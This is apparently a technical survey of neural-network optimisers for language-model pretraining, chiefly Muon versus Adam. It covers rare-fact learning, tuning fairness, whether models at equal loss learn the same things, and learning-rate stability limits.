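| Optimiser | Diagonal vectors: common fact | Diagonal vectors: rare fact | Axis-aligned vectors: common fact | Axis-aligned vectors: rare fact |
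|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Sign descent | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Muon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the diagonal vectors, sign descent makes no progress on the rare fact until the error on the common one has fallen to a ninth of its initial value, when the off-diagonal entries of the gradient change sign. Given the same small learning rate, sign descent and Muon would finish learning both facts after about the same number of steps, so the example shows a difference in how evenly they learn the two facts rather than in total speed. Muon's five Newton-Schulz steps would give strengths of about 0.70 for the common fact and 0.75 for the rare one, which are close enough to equal for this example.

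The example works because Adam and sign descent depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas gradient descent and Muon don't. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed this in transformers. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key matrices, so rotating both leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Two copies that differed only by such rotations stayed equivalent under gradient descent but stopped being equivalent at Adam's first step. DePavia and colleagues found that Adam had an advantage over gradient descent in a small classifier, but that rotating the data by less than six degrees could reverse it.

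### Which matrices benefit from Muon

If Muon helps by making the model store facts more evenly, it should help most in the matrices that store them. Earlier research found evidence of associative memories in the feed-forward layers and in attention's value and output matrices, which determine what information a head passes on. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends, so they should benefit less.

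In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on models with 160 million parameters. They trained some matrices with Muon and the rest with Adam, and measured the loss after 10,000 steps. Gated feed-forward layers have an extra matrix whose output multiplies another matrix's output.

| Matrices updated by Muon | Loss, ungated | Loss, gated |
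|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Value and output | 3.764 | 3.687 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All attention and feed-forward | 3.565 | 3.513 |

In the ungated model, using Muon for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 94% of the full improvement. Using it only for the value and output matrices gave 45%, and using it only for the query and key matrices gave 9%. The number of parameters can't explain the difference between these last two results, because the two pairs of matrices are the same size. The percentages were similar in the gated model, and a model with 700 million parameters showed the same pattern.

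Singh found dependence on coordinates in the query and key matrices, but Muon has only a small effect there, so this dependence alone isn't enough for Muon to give a large benefit. Something else must make the dependence harmful in the value, output and feed-forward matrices, and a plausible candidate is that they store many facts that occur with unequal frequency.

One weakness of the ablation is that Wang and colleagues tuned the overall learning rates but left Muon's unchanged when they applied it to only some matrices. If Adam's learning rate was especially unsuitable for the feed-forward layers, replacing Adam there would help most for reasons unrelated to facts. Tuning the rate separately for each type of matrix would test this. The models also normalised their queries and keys, which may have reduced the optimiser's influence on them.

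### Learning facts of unequal frequency

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of frequency more directly with questions about 32,768 invented people. The most common person appeared in 196,608 training examples, while the 16,384 rarest appeared in six each. They measured how often a model produced the correct first token of an answer.

Adam, Muon and gradient descent with momentum all reached nearly perfect accuracy on facts about the people who appeared most often in the training data. Gradient descent had trouble with the rare people, Adam did better, and Muon learned them fastest. Using Muon only for the value, output and feed-forward matrices kept much of the benefit, while using it only for queries and keys helped little. The difference between optimisers could be much smaller on ordinary text, because this task contains almost nothing but facts to memorise.

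A theorem supports this explanation in a simplified setting. A single matrix stores K facts, and a softmax turns its output into probabilities. The keys are perpendicular vectors of length one, and so are the values. The facts fall into two groups, one more frequent than the other, and all facts within a group are equally frequent. The weights start at zero, the optimisers have no momentum, and sign descent stands in for Adam.

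The gradient's singular values are then nearly equal to the facts' frequencies, apart from a correction due to the softmax that becomes negligible as K grows. Now take a step large enough to give the best-learned fact a probability of at least 1 − ε:

- With Muon, even the worst-learned fact gets a probability of at least 1 − ε(1 + O(log K / K)), which is almost the same.
- With gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact approaches zero as K grows.
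- With sign descent, the result depends on the vectors. Some choices give balanced learning, while with others the worst-learned fact gets a probability of at most the order of ε^(−0.7) K^(−0.3), which also approaches zero.

Wang and colleagues extended the result for Muon to any number of steps. For Adam, the theorem proves only that bad sets of vectors exist, not that real models use them.

The assumption that the vectors are perpendicular is also strong, because it requires at least as many dimensions as facts. Wang and colleagues found average angles close to 90 degrees for 3,000 facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, and their small overlaps can add up when a matrix stores far more facts than it has dimensions.

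Later theoretical work reached similar conclusions about rare facts. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) found Muon particularly effective when fact frequencies follow a power law with many rare facts. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) proved that Muon has an advantage in a related model. These proofs compare Muon with gradient descent, so they give little information about its advantage over Adam.

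### Curvature and norms

Another explanation of Adam's advantage over gradient descent, from research cited by Wang and colleagues, is that curvature can differ greatly between groups of weights. A single learning rate low enough for the most sharply curved group is too low for the others, and Adam compensates by adjusting the step size for each weight.

Word frequencies can themselves create uneven curvature. Kunstner and colleagues considered a linear softmax model that has begun to recognise a class with frequency π and gives it probability p on its own examples. For the weights that produce this class's score, they showed that when there are many classes

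gradient ≈ (1 − p) π x̄

curvature ≈ p(1 − p) π H̄

where x̄ is the class's average input and H̄ is the average of xxᵀ over its inputs. Both are proportional to π, so dividing by the size of the gradient also roughly corrects for the curvature. The two explanations are therefore compatible, at least for the readout. But curvature can also vary for reasons unrelated to frequency, such as a layer's depth, and frequencies alone may not account for all of Adam's advantage.

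A more abstract account describes all three update rules as steepest descent. The optimiser picks the update Δ that minimises

⟨G, Δ⟩ + (λ/2) ‖Δ‖²

where ⟨G, Δ⟩ is the predicted change in loss and the other term penalises large updates. Measuring the size of Δ by its ordinary length gives gradient descent. Measuring it by the largest entry gives sign descent, and measuring it by the largest singular value gives Muon, in both cases up to the overall step size. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why one measure of size works better than another for language models. Their account of fact storage could provide the missing reason, so it complements the steepest-descent description rather than competing with it.

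### How tuning affects the comparison

A new optimiser can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a poorly tuned older one. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and continued until no change did. At larger sizes, they tuned only the settings that mattered most or extrapolated those settings from smaller models.

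In a widely used recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters, improving the learning rate alone let AdamW reach the same loss with as few as half the tokens. A weak baseline could therefore account for all of the twofold speedup over AdamW that several papers had claimed for new optimisers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative reduced the tokens needed by more than a factor of 1.4, and the advantage shrank in larger models. However, in models of up to 520 million parameters, Muon and other optimisers that multiply the gradient by matrices beat those that adjust each weight separately.

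Using identical settings for all optimisers doesn't make a comparison fair, because the best settings can differ between optimisers. Lion, a variant of sign descent, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW. *MONA* (2026) nevertheless compares optimisers by changing only the optimiser and keeping the learning rate, schedule and batch size the same. *ARO* (2026) instead recommends tuning the learning rate for each optimiser, while using the same optimiser for all parameters outside the hidden layers.

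The ablation by Wang and colleagues probably exaggerates Muon's advantage. According to the refitted Chinchilla formula, an optimiser that made 2.6 billion tokens as useful as 1.4 times that number would lower the loss by about 0.09. In the ablation, Muon's loss was 0.36 lower than Adam's. Shi and colleagues trained Llama models with 130 million parameters and found perplexities of 24.46 with AdamW and 21.64 with Muon, a difference in loss of 0.12. At 350 million parameters, the difference was 0.06. These experiments used different data and settings, but they suggest that Adam did unusually badly in the ablation. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues turned off weight decay for both optimisers.

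The gap between AdamW and Muon may also depend on the length of training. *T-MUON* (2026) reports short runs in which a small GPT model reached a perplexity of 65.99 with AdamW and 41.87 with Muon, while a larger model reached 221.50 and 55.90. A larger model should not have over three times the perplexity of a smaller one, so AdamW had evidently not trained it properly. In longer runs with GPT models of the same two sizes, the results were much closer. The small model reached 28.97 with AdamW and 27.94 with Muon, and the larger one reached 20.96 and 20.47.

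Careful benchmarks can still rank optimisers differently. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that AdEMAMix and MARS, two optimisers designed to average out gradient noise, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference from their own results to batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while the other benchmark's most thoroughly tuned runs used 20,000 to 100,000. Their explanation would make sense if many of the weak directions in a small batch's gradient are mostly noise, since Muon strengthens them along with the useful ones.

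But batch size can't fully explain the disagreement. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) notes that AdEMAMix and MARS also worked particularly well with large batches in the other benchmark. Wen and colleagues add that the other benchmark's larger runs used learning rates well below those they found best, and that they tuned Muon's rate separately for the embeddings. It is unclear how much of the disagreement would remain if both groups tuned their runs in the same way.

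### Muon in large models

Developers have started to use Muon for some of the largest models. Shi and colleagues, citing the developers' reports, list DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 among the models pre-trained with it. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Wen and colleagues say Kimi K2 was trained with a variant called Muon-clip. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, an article about making Muon faster, also lists GLM-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking.

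Smaller projects also use Muon. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), the technical report on a family of Portuguese models, describes full training with Muon for the attention and feed-forward weights and AdamW for the embeddings and normalisation layers. The developers chose this combination after a pilot on about 25 billion tokens, in which the size of the gradient changed less erratically with Muon than with AdamW alone.

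These choices show that Muon is practical at very large scale, but they aren't evidence that it works by helping models learn rare facts. A developer might choose it because training is more stable or needs slightly fewer tokens. To test the explanation at that scale, one could train two otherwise identical models to the same average loss, one with AdamW and one with Muon, both carefully tuned, and then compare their accuracy on facts whose frequency in the training text is known.

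## Whether models with the same loss have learned the same things

Muon usually reaches a given loss in fewer steps than AdamW, and in small experiments models trained with it learn rare facts more evenly. Muon might only speed up training, in which case AdamW would produce much the same model a little later. Or the two optimisers might produce different models even at the same loss.

Suppose one model is trained with AdamW and another with Muon, each until it first reaches the same held-out loss. If the optimiser only affects speed, the two models should agree on every other measure, such as accuracy on rare facts or the loss after further training, apart from differences about as large as those between runs with different random seeds. A comparison at equal steps or equal compute is a less direct test, because the faster optimiser usually has a lower loss and may do better on other tests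 for that reason alone.

Two models can have the same average loss but predict different tokens well. Even if they assign identical probabilities throughout the pre-training text, they may have different internal representations of it and behave differently on unfamiliar input.

### The argument that optimisers alter solutions

The loss of a neural network has many minima. The architecture determines which functions the network can represent, and the optimiser affects which of them training can reach. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that a simpler picture has misled researchers, in which the loss has a single minimum and optimisers that converge differ only in speed. They want researchers to design optimisers for the kind of solution training reaches as well as for speed.

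One of their examples is an optimiser that favours networks with many weights near zero. It multiplies the update of each weight θ by |θ|^β. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small unless they need to grow for the loss to fall, and one can delete many of them after training with little harm. This makes the network easier to compress, though training is slower.

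Pascanu and colleagues' own experiments use small networks that classify handwritten digits. In one, a network learned three versions of the task in succession, each with the pixels rearranged differently. They compared AdamW, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on batches, and Shampoo, which takes account of how weights interact. With Shampoo, the network forgot less of the earlier versions, and its internal representations had a lower effective rank. The networks did not have equal losses, because the researchers tuned each optimiser separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each version.

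In another experiment, a network trained for one epoch on each pair of digits in turn, so the optimisers were compared after the same number of steps. With Adam, the network was accurate only on the last pair, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments. These examples are weak evidence about language models, which usually see a mixture of all their training text throughout.

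### Which solution an optimiser prefers

A small regression problem shows how two optimisers can reach zero loss with different weights. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, considered a matrix W that has to map one input x to one output y. Starting from zero and taking ever smaller steps, sign descent, which stands in for Adam, reaches

W = y sign(x)ᵀ / ‖x‖₁

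while a simplified Muon reaches

W = y xᵀ / ‖x‖₂²

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries, and ‖x‖₂ is its Euclidean length. Of all the matrices that solve the problem, the first has the smallest max-norm (the largest absolute value of any entry), and the second has the smallest spectral norm (the largest singular value).

For the training input x = (3, 1) and target y = 10, sign descent gives the weights (2.5, 2.5) and Muon gives (3, 1). Both solutions produce exactly 10 for this input, so both have a training loss of zero. For the new input (1, 3), the first gives 10 and the second gives 6.

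Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved a related result for deeper networks that sort a fixed set of examples into two classes. Their networks are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, larger weights make it more confident and reduce the loss further. The weights keep growing, so the interesting question is which direction θ/‖θ‖ they settle into. The margin of a direction is

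γ = minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ/‖θ‖)

where f is the network's output and the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. It measures how clearly the network classifies its least certain example when the weights have a fixed size.

The right measure of that size depends on the optimiser. Adam tends towards a large margin in the max-norm, Muon in a norm equal to the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices, and gradient descent with momentum in the ordinary (Euclidean) length. The theorem assumes that the direction of the weights converges, that the margin stays positive and that the learning rate decays suitably. Even under these assumptions, it guarantees only that the direction satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, so another direction may have a larger margin.

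Pre-training on text violates several of these assumptions. Text is not fully predictable, so the loss can't approach zero. Training for about one pass over the text also stops long before the limit the theorem describes. Transformers with normalisation and residual connections aren't homogeneous either.

Weight decay bounds the weights even when the model's predictions aren't perfect. Muon's step with weight decay λ is W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU, where U has a spectral norm of 1. If the spectral norm of W is at most 1/λ before the step, it is at most (1 − ηλ)/λ + η = 1/λ afterwards. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound for Muon and a corresponding one for AdamW. The AdamW bound limits each entry of W to 1/λ if training converges. With λ = 0.1, that limit is 10. Transformer weights are normally far smaller, so the bound alone rules out very few AdamW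 solutions.

### Flatness and transfer at equal loss

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) give the most direct evidence that models with the same loss can have learned different things. They trained models to fill in masked tokens in artificial text generated by a random grammar, a hidden Markov model (which generates tokens from a chain of hidden states) or an existing language model. Since they knew how the text was generated, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and train models to nearly that level. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal vectors to see whether it could extract information such as a word's role in the grammar.

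Further training after the pre-training loss had levelled off still improved accuracy on these downstream tasks. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones with almost the same loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 235-million-parameter model with an additional objective meant to worsen its downstream performance without raising its pre-training loss. The table compares this model with an ordinary one of the same size and with a hypothetical look-up table that outputs the exact probabilities.

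| Model | Pre-training loss | Task A accuracy (%) | Task B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Additional harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The look-up table has the best possible loss but the worst accuracy, so good predictions don't guarantee useful internal representations. The experiment doesn't compare optimisers, because the ordinary models all used AdamW.

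In these comparisons, flatter models were more accurate. Liu and colleagues measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian, which sums the curvature of the loss in all directions, whereas sharpness is the curvature in the steepest direction only. A lower trace means a flatter loss. For a third grammar task, ordinary training gave a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the harmful training gave a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. In larger models on the grammar text, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 while accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

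Their theory explains why SGD moves towards flatter solutions even after the loss has stopped falling. It can be illustrated with a valley whose floor has the same loss everywhere. The curvature across the valley, h(s), depends on the position s along the floor, and at a distance x from the floor the loss is higher by ½h(s)x². Language modelling always has gradient noise, because the next token remains uncertain. When the model's probabilities are exactly right and each batch contains one example, the variance of this noise equals the curvature h(s).

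The noise pushes the weights away from the floor and the gradient pulls them back, which makes the average of x² about η/2, where η is the learning rate. The average extra loss is then ηh(s)/4. This is smaller where the valley is wider, so each step moves the weights along the floor by about −η²h′(s)/4. With a batch of B examples, this drift is B times weaker. The drift is very slow, because the number of steps needed to move a fixed distance is proportional to 1/η².

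The proof covers SGD and starts from a perfect solution, while the experiments used AdamW. Liu and colleagues also didn't vary flatness on its own, so the measurements can't show that it caused the better transfer. They did prove a causal connection in one small case, where a model has to restore a missing bracket in a balanced sequence. It can do this by counting left and right brackets with two neurons, or by combining many random neurons whose outputs partly cancel. Both solutions predict the bracket perfectly, but the cancelling one is sharper. The flattest solution counts the brackets, so it also gives the right count for unbalanced sequences.

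Measuring flatness is problematic, as Pascanu and colleagues point out, because models that compute the same function can differ in flatness. For example, if a model multiplies two weights u and v and its loss is ½(uv − 1)², the trace of the Hessian at any solution with uv = 1 is u² + v². The trace is 2 for u = v = 1 and just over 100 for u = 10 and v = 0.1. A difference in flatness between Muon and AdamW models could likewise reflect only how the weights are scaled, not what the models have learned. A test on ordinary text would have to account for this and for the learning-rate schedule, which also affects how well a model fine-tunes. It would also have to match the models' losses while they are still falling, because training a model on real text to the lowest possible loss is not yet practical.

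### The rank of feed-forward representations

Muon gives weak directions of a gradient as much weight as strong ones, so one might expect a Muon model to use more directions internally. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, measured this inside the feed-forward layers. They worked out what share pᵢ of the variance lies along each of the main directions, and from this the participation ratio

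R = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

which is a strict form of effective rank. Four directions with equal shares give 4. If one direction has 70% of the variance and three others have 10% each, R is only 1.9.

Jha and Reagen made the feed-forward layers one to eight times as wide as the model's main vectors and fitted a power law to how the effective rank, R, grew with width. For the rarest tokens, which together made up about a third of the text, the exponent was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon, so doubling the width raised the effective rank by about 36% with AdamW and roughly doubled it with Muon. Tuning the learning rate did not close the gap, and the exponents were similar in larger models with about 350 million parameters.

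These comparisons are at equal numbers of tokens. To compare models at roughly equal loss, Jha and Reagen trained some for 12,000 steps with AdamW and others for 6,000 steps with a low-rank version of Dion, an optimiser related to Muon. This version equalises only one sixteenth of the directions in an update. The models had similar perplexities, but the exponent relating effective rank to width, measured over all tokens, was 0.50 with Dion and 0.03 with AdamW. With AdamW, effective rank no longer grew reliably with width. AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 at 6,000 steps, so training it for longer had widened the difference.

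This is good evidence that equal loss doesn't imply equal internal structure, at least in small models, but it doesn't test Muon at equal loss. Also, an exponent describes how rank grows with width, so a model with a lower exponent could have a higher rank at a particular width.

Raising the share of directions that Dion equalises from one sixteenth to one half increased the exponent for rare tokens from 0.40 to 0.88. Jha and Reagen also tested a change to the architecture, halving the number of attention heads while keeping the parameter count the same. In 28 of 30 comparisons, this shifted the exponent less than replacing AdamW with the best alternative optimiser did.

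### Robustness and transfer with Muon

If higher-rank representations contain richer features, they should help on unfamiliar data. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 and 354 million parameters, then added typing errors to the test text. The Muon models had lower perplexity than the Adam models for every type of error. They also had lower perplexity after fine-tuning on each of three instruction datasets, although the researchers fine-tuned all the models with Adam. By a more lenient measure than R, the average effective rank of the smaller model's layer representations was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam.

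These models had equal training budgets and separately tuned learning rates, but not equal losses. If the Muon models already predicted clean text better, we would expect them to predict text with a few typing errors better too. The results show that Muon can be the better choice for a given budget, but not that it learns different features at the same loss.

Ruan and colleagues do compare the optimisers at equal loss in theory. They use a linear classifier in which each class has one feature of its own and another that it shares with related classes, as breeds of dog might. They prove that when the training loss first reaches a given value, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam, where the margin is the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest. The proof assumes a very large number of equally common classes and optimisers without momentum. The theorem therefore supports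 the explanation only in a simple model, and testing it in transformers would require experiments at matched losses.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

To test whether AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate regions of weight space, Zhang and colleagues looked for paths between trained models along which the loss stays low. The loss barrier of a path is the largest amount by which the loss along it exceeds a straight line between the losses at its two end points.

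Two transformers can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the researchers first matched up neurons and attention heads. A straight path between two models trained with the same optimiser then had a barrier of 0.18 to 0.45. When they let the path bend once and trained the position of the bend, the barrier fell to 0.01 to 0.06. The models were GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters, all trained for the same number of steps.

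Zhang and colleagues also found a path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, each with about 50 million parameters. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end and at most 3.55 at the points they measured in between. Along the path, the stable rank rose steadily from 60.6 to 139.9. Stable rank is the sum of a weight matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of them, so it is high when many directions have similar strength.

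The models were compared at equal steps, but their final losses differed by only 0.03, which seems unlikely to explain why their stable ranks differed by a factor of more than two. However, low-loss paths connected the optimisers' solutions. Zhang and colleagues proved that a barrier can exist between AdamW and Muon solutions, but their example is a two-neuron network with specially chosen data. Still, a low-loss path doesn't show that the models at its ends know the same things. Models in the middle of such paths even did better on unfamiliar text than one would expect from the losses at either end.

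### Fine-tuning with a different optimiser

Differences in the weights could matter when training continues. Qu and colleagues pre-trained two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with Adam and one with Muon. They tuned the models to similar scores on CORE, a combined set of benchmarks, so the comparison is closer to one at equal ability than at equal loss. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text with both optimisers, choosing the best learning rate for each combination.

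The table gives the perplexity after fine-tuning as a fraction of the perplexity before it, so lower is better. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small low-rank correction.

| Fine-tuning method | Pre-trained with Muon | Pre-trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Muon, all weights | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Adam, all weights | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| Muon with LoRA | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| Adam with LoRA | 0.733 | 0.721 |

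In full fine-tuning, switching optimisers left perplexity about 3% higher for the Muon model and 1% higher for the Adam model. Each model did best with the optimiser used to pre-train it, so the gap can't simply mean that one optimiser is better for fine-tuning. The best learning rate was also lower after a switch. Qu and colleagues conclude that updates from a mismatched optimiser disrupt what the model has learned. The gap was smaller with LoRA, which is consistent with smaller changes doing less damage.

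On the larger Llama 2 7B, which was pre-trained with Adam, full fine-tuning on mathematics gave 61.7% accuracy with Adam and 57.4% with Muon, while LoRA gave 59.6% with both. Commonsense reasoning showed no difference. No version of Llama pre-trained with Muon exists for comparison, so Muon might just have been worse for that mathematics task.

The results with the two 561-million-parameter models are among the best evidence that Muon and Adam produce different solutions, because models with similar scores responded differently to the same further training. But only one model was pre-trained with each optimiser, so it is unclear how much the penalty for switching optimisers would vary between pre-training runs. This penalty also makes the results of Ruan and colleagues more striking, because their Muon models did better after fine-tuning despite switching to Adam.

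### Losing a bias towards simple solutions

Learning many things at once can also be a disadvantage. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains this with a two-layer linear network, where the relation between inputs and outputs has several components, each with a strength s. Gradient descent from small weights learns each component in time proportional to 1/s, so it learns the strongest first. A simplified Muon learns all components at the same rate, so each takes time proportional to √s. With strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker component as the stronger one, while the simplified Muon takes half as long.

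Gradient descent learns simple solutions before complicated ones, which can help it find a rule that several tasks share. In one experiment, a network had to translate the numbers 1 to 4 from seven input codes into seven output formats, but was trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. Both SGD and the simplified Muon learned these 14 perfectly, so their training loss was equal, but only the SGD network also worked on the other 35. Its shared layer had an effective rank of about 4, the number of dimensions the task requires. The Muon network's rank was much higher because it had memorised the combinations separately.

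A two-layer transformer showed a similar difference. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. After training with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but after training with Muon it could not.

A bias towards simplicity doesn't always help. Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to images of handwritten digits so that its position also indicated the correct digit. When the pixel was faint, models trained with SGD relied more on the digit's shape, which is the useful feature. When it was brighter, they relied more on the pixel, and models trained with Muon did better.

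These experiments mainly compare Muon with SGD, which developers don't use to train large language models. AdamW may already lack some of the same bias, so the results don't show what developers would lose by switching from AdamW to Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues cite other research in which GPT-2 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorised more than those trained with Adam, but they leave open whether this is true of larger models.

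Effective rank is also hard to interpret. Ruan and colleagues treat a high rank as a sign of rich features, but in the translation task it was a sign of memorisation. Pascanu and colleagues found a lower rank with Shampoo and considered it an advantage, although Gronich and Vardi note that Shampoo without its accumulated statistics makes the same kind of update as Muon. We therefore can't tell from rank alone which model has learned more.

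### Losses on other data sets

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan et al., 2025) compared models' losses on one data set with their losses on another. Models pre-trained on the same data fell close to a single curve, so a model's loss on one data set largely determined its loss on the other. Changing the pre-training data moved models to a different curve, but changing their size, the optimiser settings or even the architecture, from a transformer to Mamba, made little difference.

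Reading such a curve at one point means comparing models with equal loss. If different optimisers or architectures gave models broadly different knowledge, some of these models should do much better than others on the second data set. The result is therefore strong evidence against large differences across ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about replacing AdamW with Muon, which is a bigger change than adjusting an optimiser's settings.

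Models with the same average loss could easily differ in narrower ways, because a large gain on a few tokens can lower the average as much as a tiny gain on all the others. One model could be better at rare facts and another slightly better everywhere else, with the same loss overall. If the second data set contained a similar share of rare facts, the two models would have the same loss there too.

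Models with different architectures can have the same average loss but differ in what they have learned. Lindqvist and Orvieto's Kimi Delta Attention model matched softmax attention on average loss but was worse at recall. A transformer and Mamba could likewise lie on almost the same loss curve but differ greatly in retrieval. Muon's advantage on rare facts might be just as hard to see in the average loss.

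Curves of this kind also can't show how a model responds to further training. The penalty for switching optimisers appears only during fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues found differences between models by training classifiers on their internal vectors. Both results are compatible with a close relation between losses.

Ruan and colleagues, however, measured robustness to typing errors as an average over a whole data set, so an improvement in it should be visible. One could plot the loss on clean text against the loss on misspelt text for many checkpoints from both optimisers. If Muon learns more robust features, its models should have a lower loss on misspelt text than the other optimiser's models with the same loss on clean text. If all the checkpoints fall on one curve, Muon's advantage in the typing-error test comes from its lower loss on clean text.

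## What limits the size of each update

Updates waste computation if they are too small, and raise the loss or make training fail if they are too large. The largest useful update depends on the curvature of the loss, the noise in the gradient and the size of the weights.

### The stability limit

Consider a single weight w with the loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The minimum is at w = 0 and the gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent gives

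w(t+1) = w(t) − ηλ w(t) = (1 − ηλ) w(t)

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2/λ

With curvature λ = 10, the limit on the learning rate is 0.2. A learning rate of 0.05 halves the weight's distance from the minimum at every step. At 0.19, each step multiplies the weight's displacement from the minimum by −0.9, so the weight jumps from one side to the other but gets closer each time. At 0.21, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

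With many weights, the same calculation applies separately to each main direction of curvature, so the largest curvature, called the sharpness, limits the learning rate. A learning rate that is small enough for the sharpest direction can make progress very slow in directions with much lower curvature. If a direction has a curvature of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.19 reduces the error there by only 0.19% per step, and halving it takes about 365 steps. In the solvable model, a pattern's curvature equals its frequency, so rare patterns have low curvature and are learned slowly.

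### Optimisers that rescale directions

If the factors by which Adam rescales each weight's update stay fixed for a while, one can collect them in a matrix M and write the update as −ηM∇L. The distance from the minimum then changes by the matrix I − ηMH at each step, where H is the Hessian. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, prove that such an optimiser is stable if

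η < 2/λ_max(S), where S = M^½ H M^½

The proof works because I − ηMH and I − ηS have the same eigenvalues. The largest eigenvalue of S is called the preconditioned sharpness.

Suppose two directions have curvatures of 100 and 1. Gradient descent has to keep its learning rate below 0.02 because of the first direction. If the preconditioner M multiplies updates in the first direction by 0.01 and leaves the second alone, both curvatures become 1 and the limit rises to 2.

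Momentum raises the limit further. When the weights jump back and forth across a steep direction, the gradient changes sign at every step, so averaging over several steps cancels much of it. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, give the highest stable preconditioned sharpness for Adam with weight decay γ as

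(2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

With β₁ = 0.9, momentum raises the limit 19-fold. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, weight decay lowers the first factor only from 2,000 to 1,999.9, so it has almost no direct effect on stability.

### The edge of stability

A learning rate can be safe at one point in training and too high at another, because the sharpness changes. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues studied gradient descent that uses all the data at every step, and found that the sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed near it for a long time. The loss no longer fell at every step, but it continued to fall over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

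The valley from the earlier explanation of flatness also illustrates why training doesn't diverge there. Its floor now slopes downhill as the valley narrows, so at position s and distance x from the floor the loss is

f(s) + ½h(s)x²

where f falls and h rises as s increases. While h is below 2/η, x shrinks and the weights follow the floor downhill into a narrower part of the valley. Once h exceeds 2/η, the weights bounce between the walls and x grows. But the bouncing also adds ½h′(s)x² to the gradient along the floor, which pushes the weights back towards the wider part. The curvature drops below 2/η, the bouncing fades and the cycle starts again.

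Following every bounce is hard in a network with many weights, so *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models the average path, called the central flow. In the valley, the average gradient along the floor is f′(s) + ½h′(s)⟨x²⟩, where ⟨x²⟩ is the average of x². For the curvature to stay at 2/η, the two terms must cancel, so ⟨x²⟩ = −2f′(s)/h′(s). One can therefore calculate the average effect of the oscillations without simulating them. In a real network, the weights can also keep moving in directions that lower the loss without increasing the sharpness.

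Central flows accurately predicted the long-term paths of small networks, but computing them is feasible only for small networks on small data sets. They become less accurate at high learning rates and generally work less well with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, than with squared error.

### Language models near the limit

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in more than 100 AdamW pre-training runs, using models with 43 to 787 million parameters. Differences between batches also affect stability, so comparing the sharpness with a fixed limit would not have been enough.

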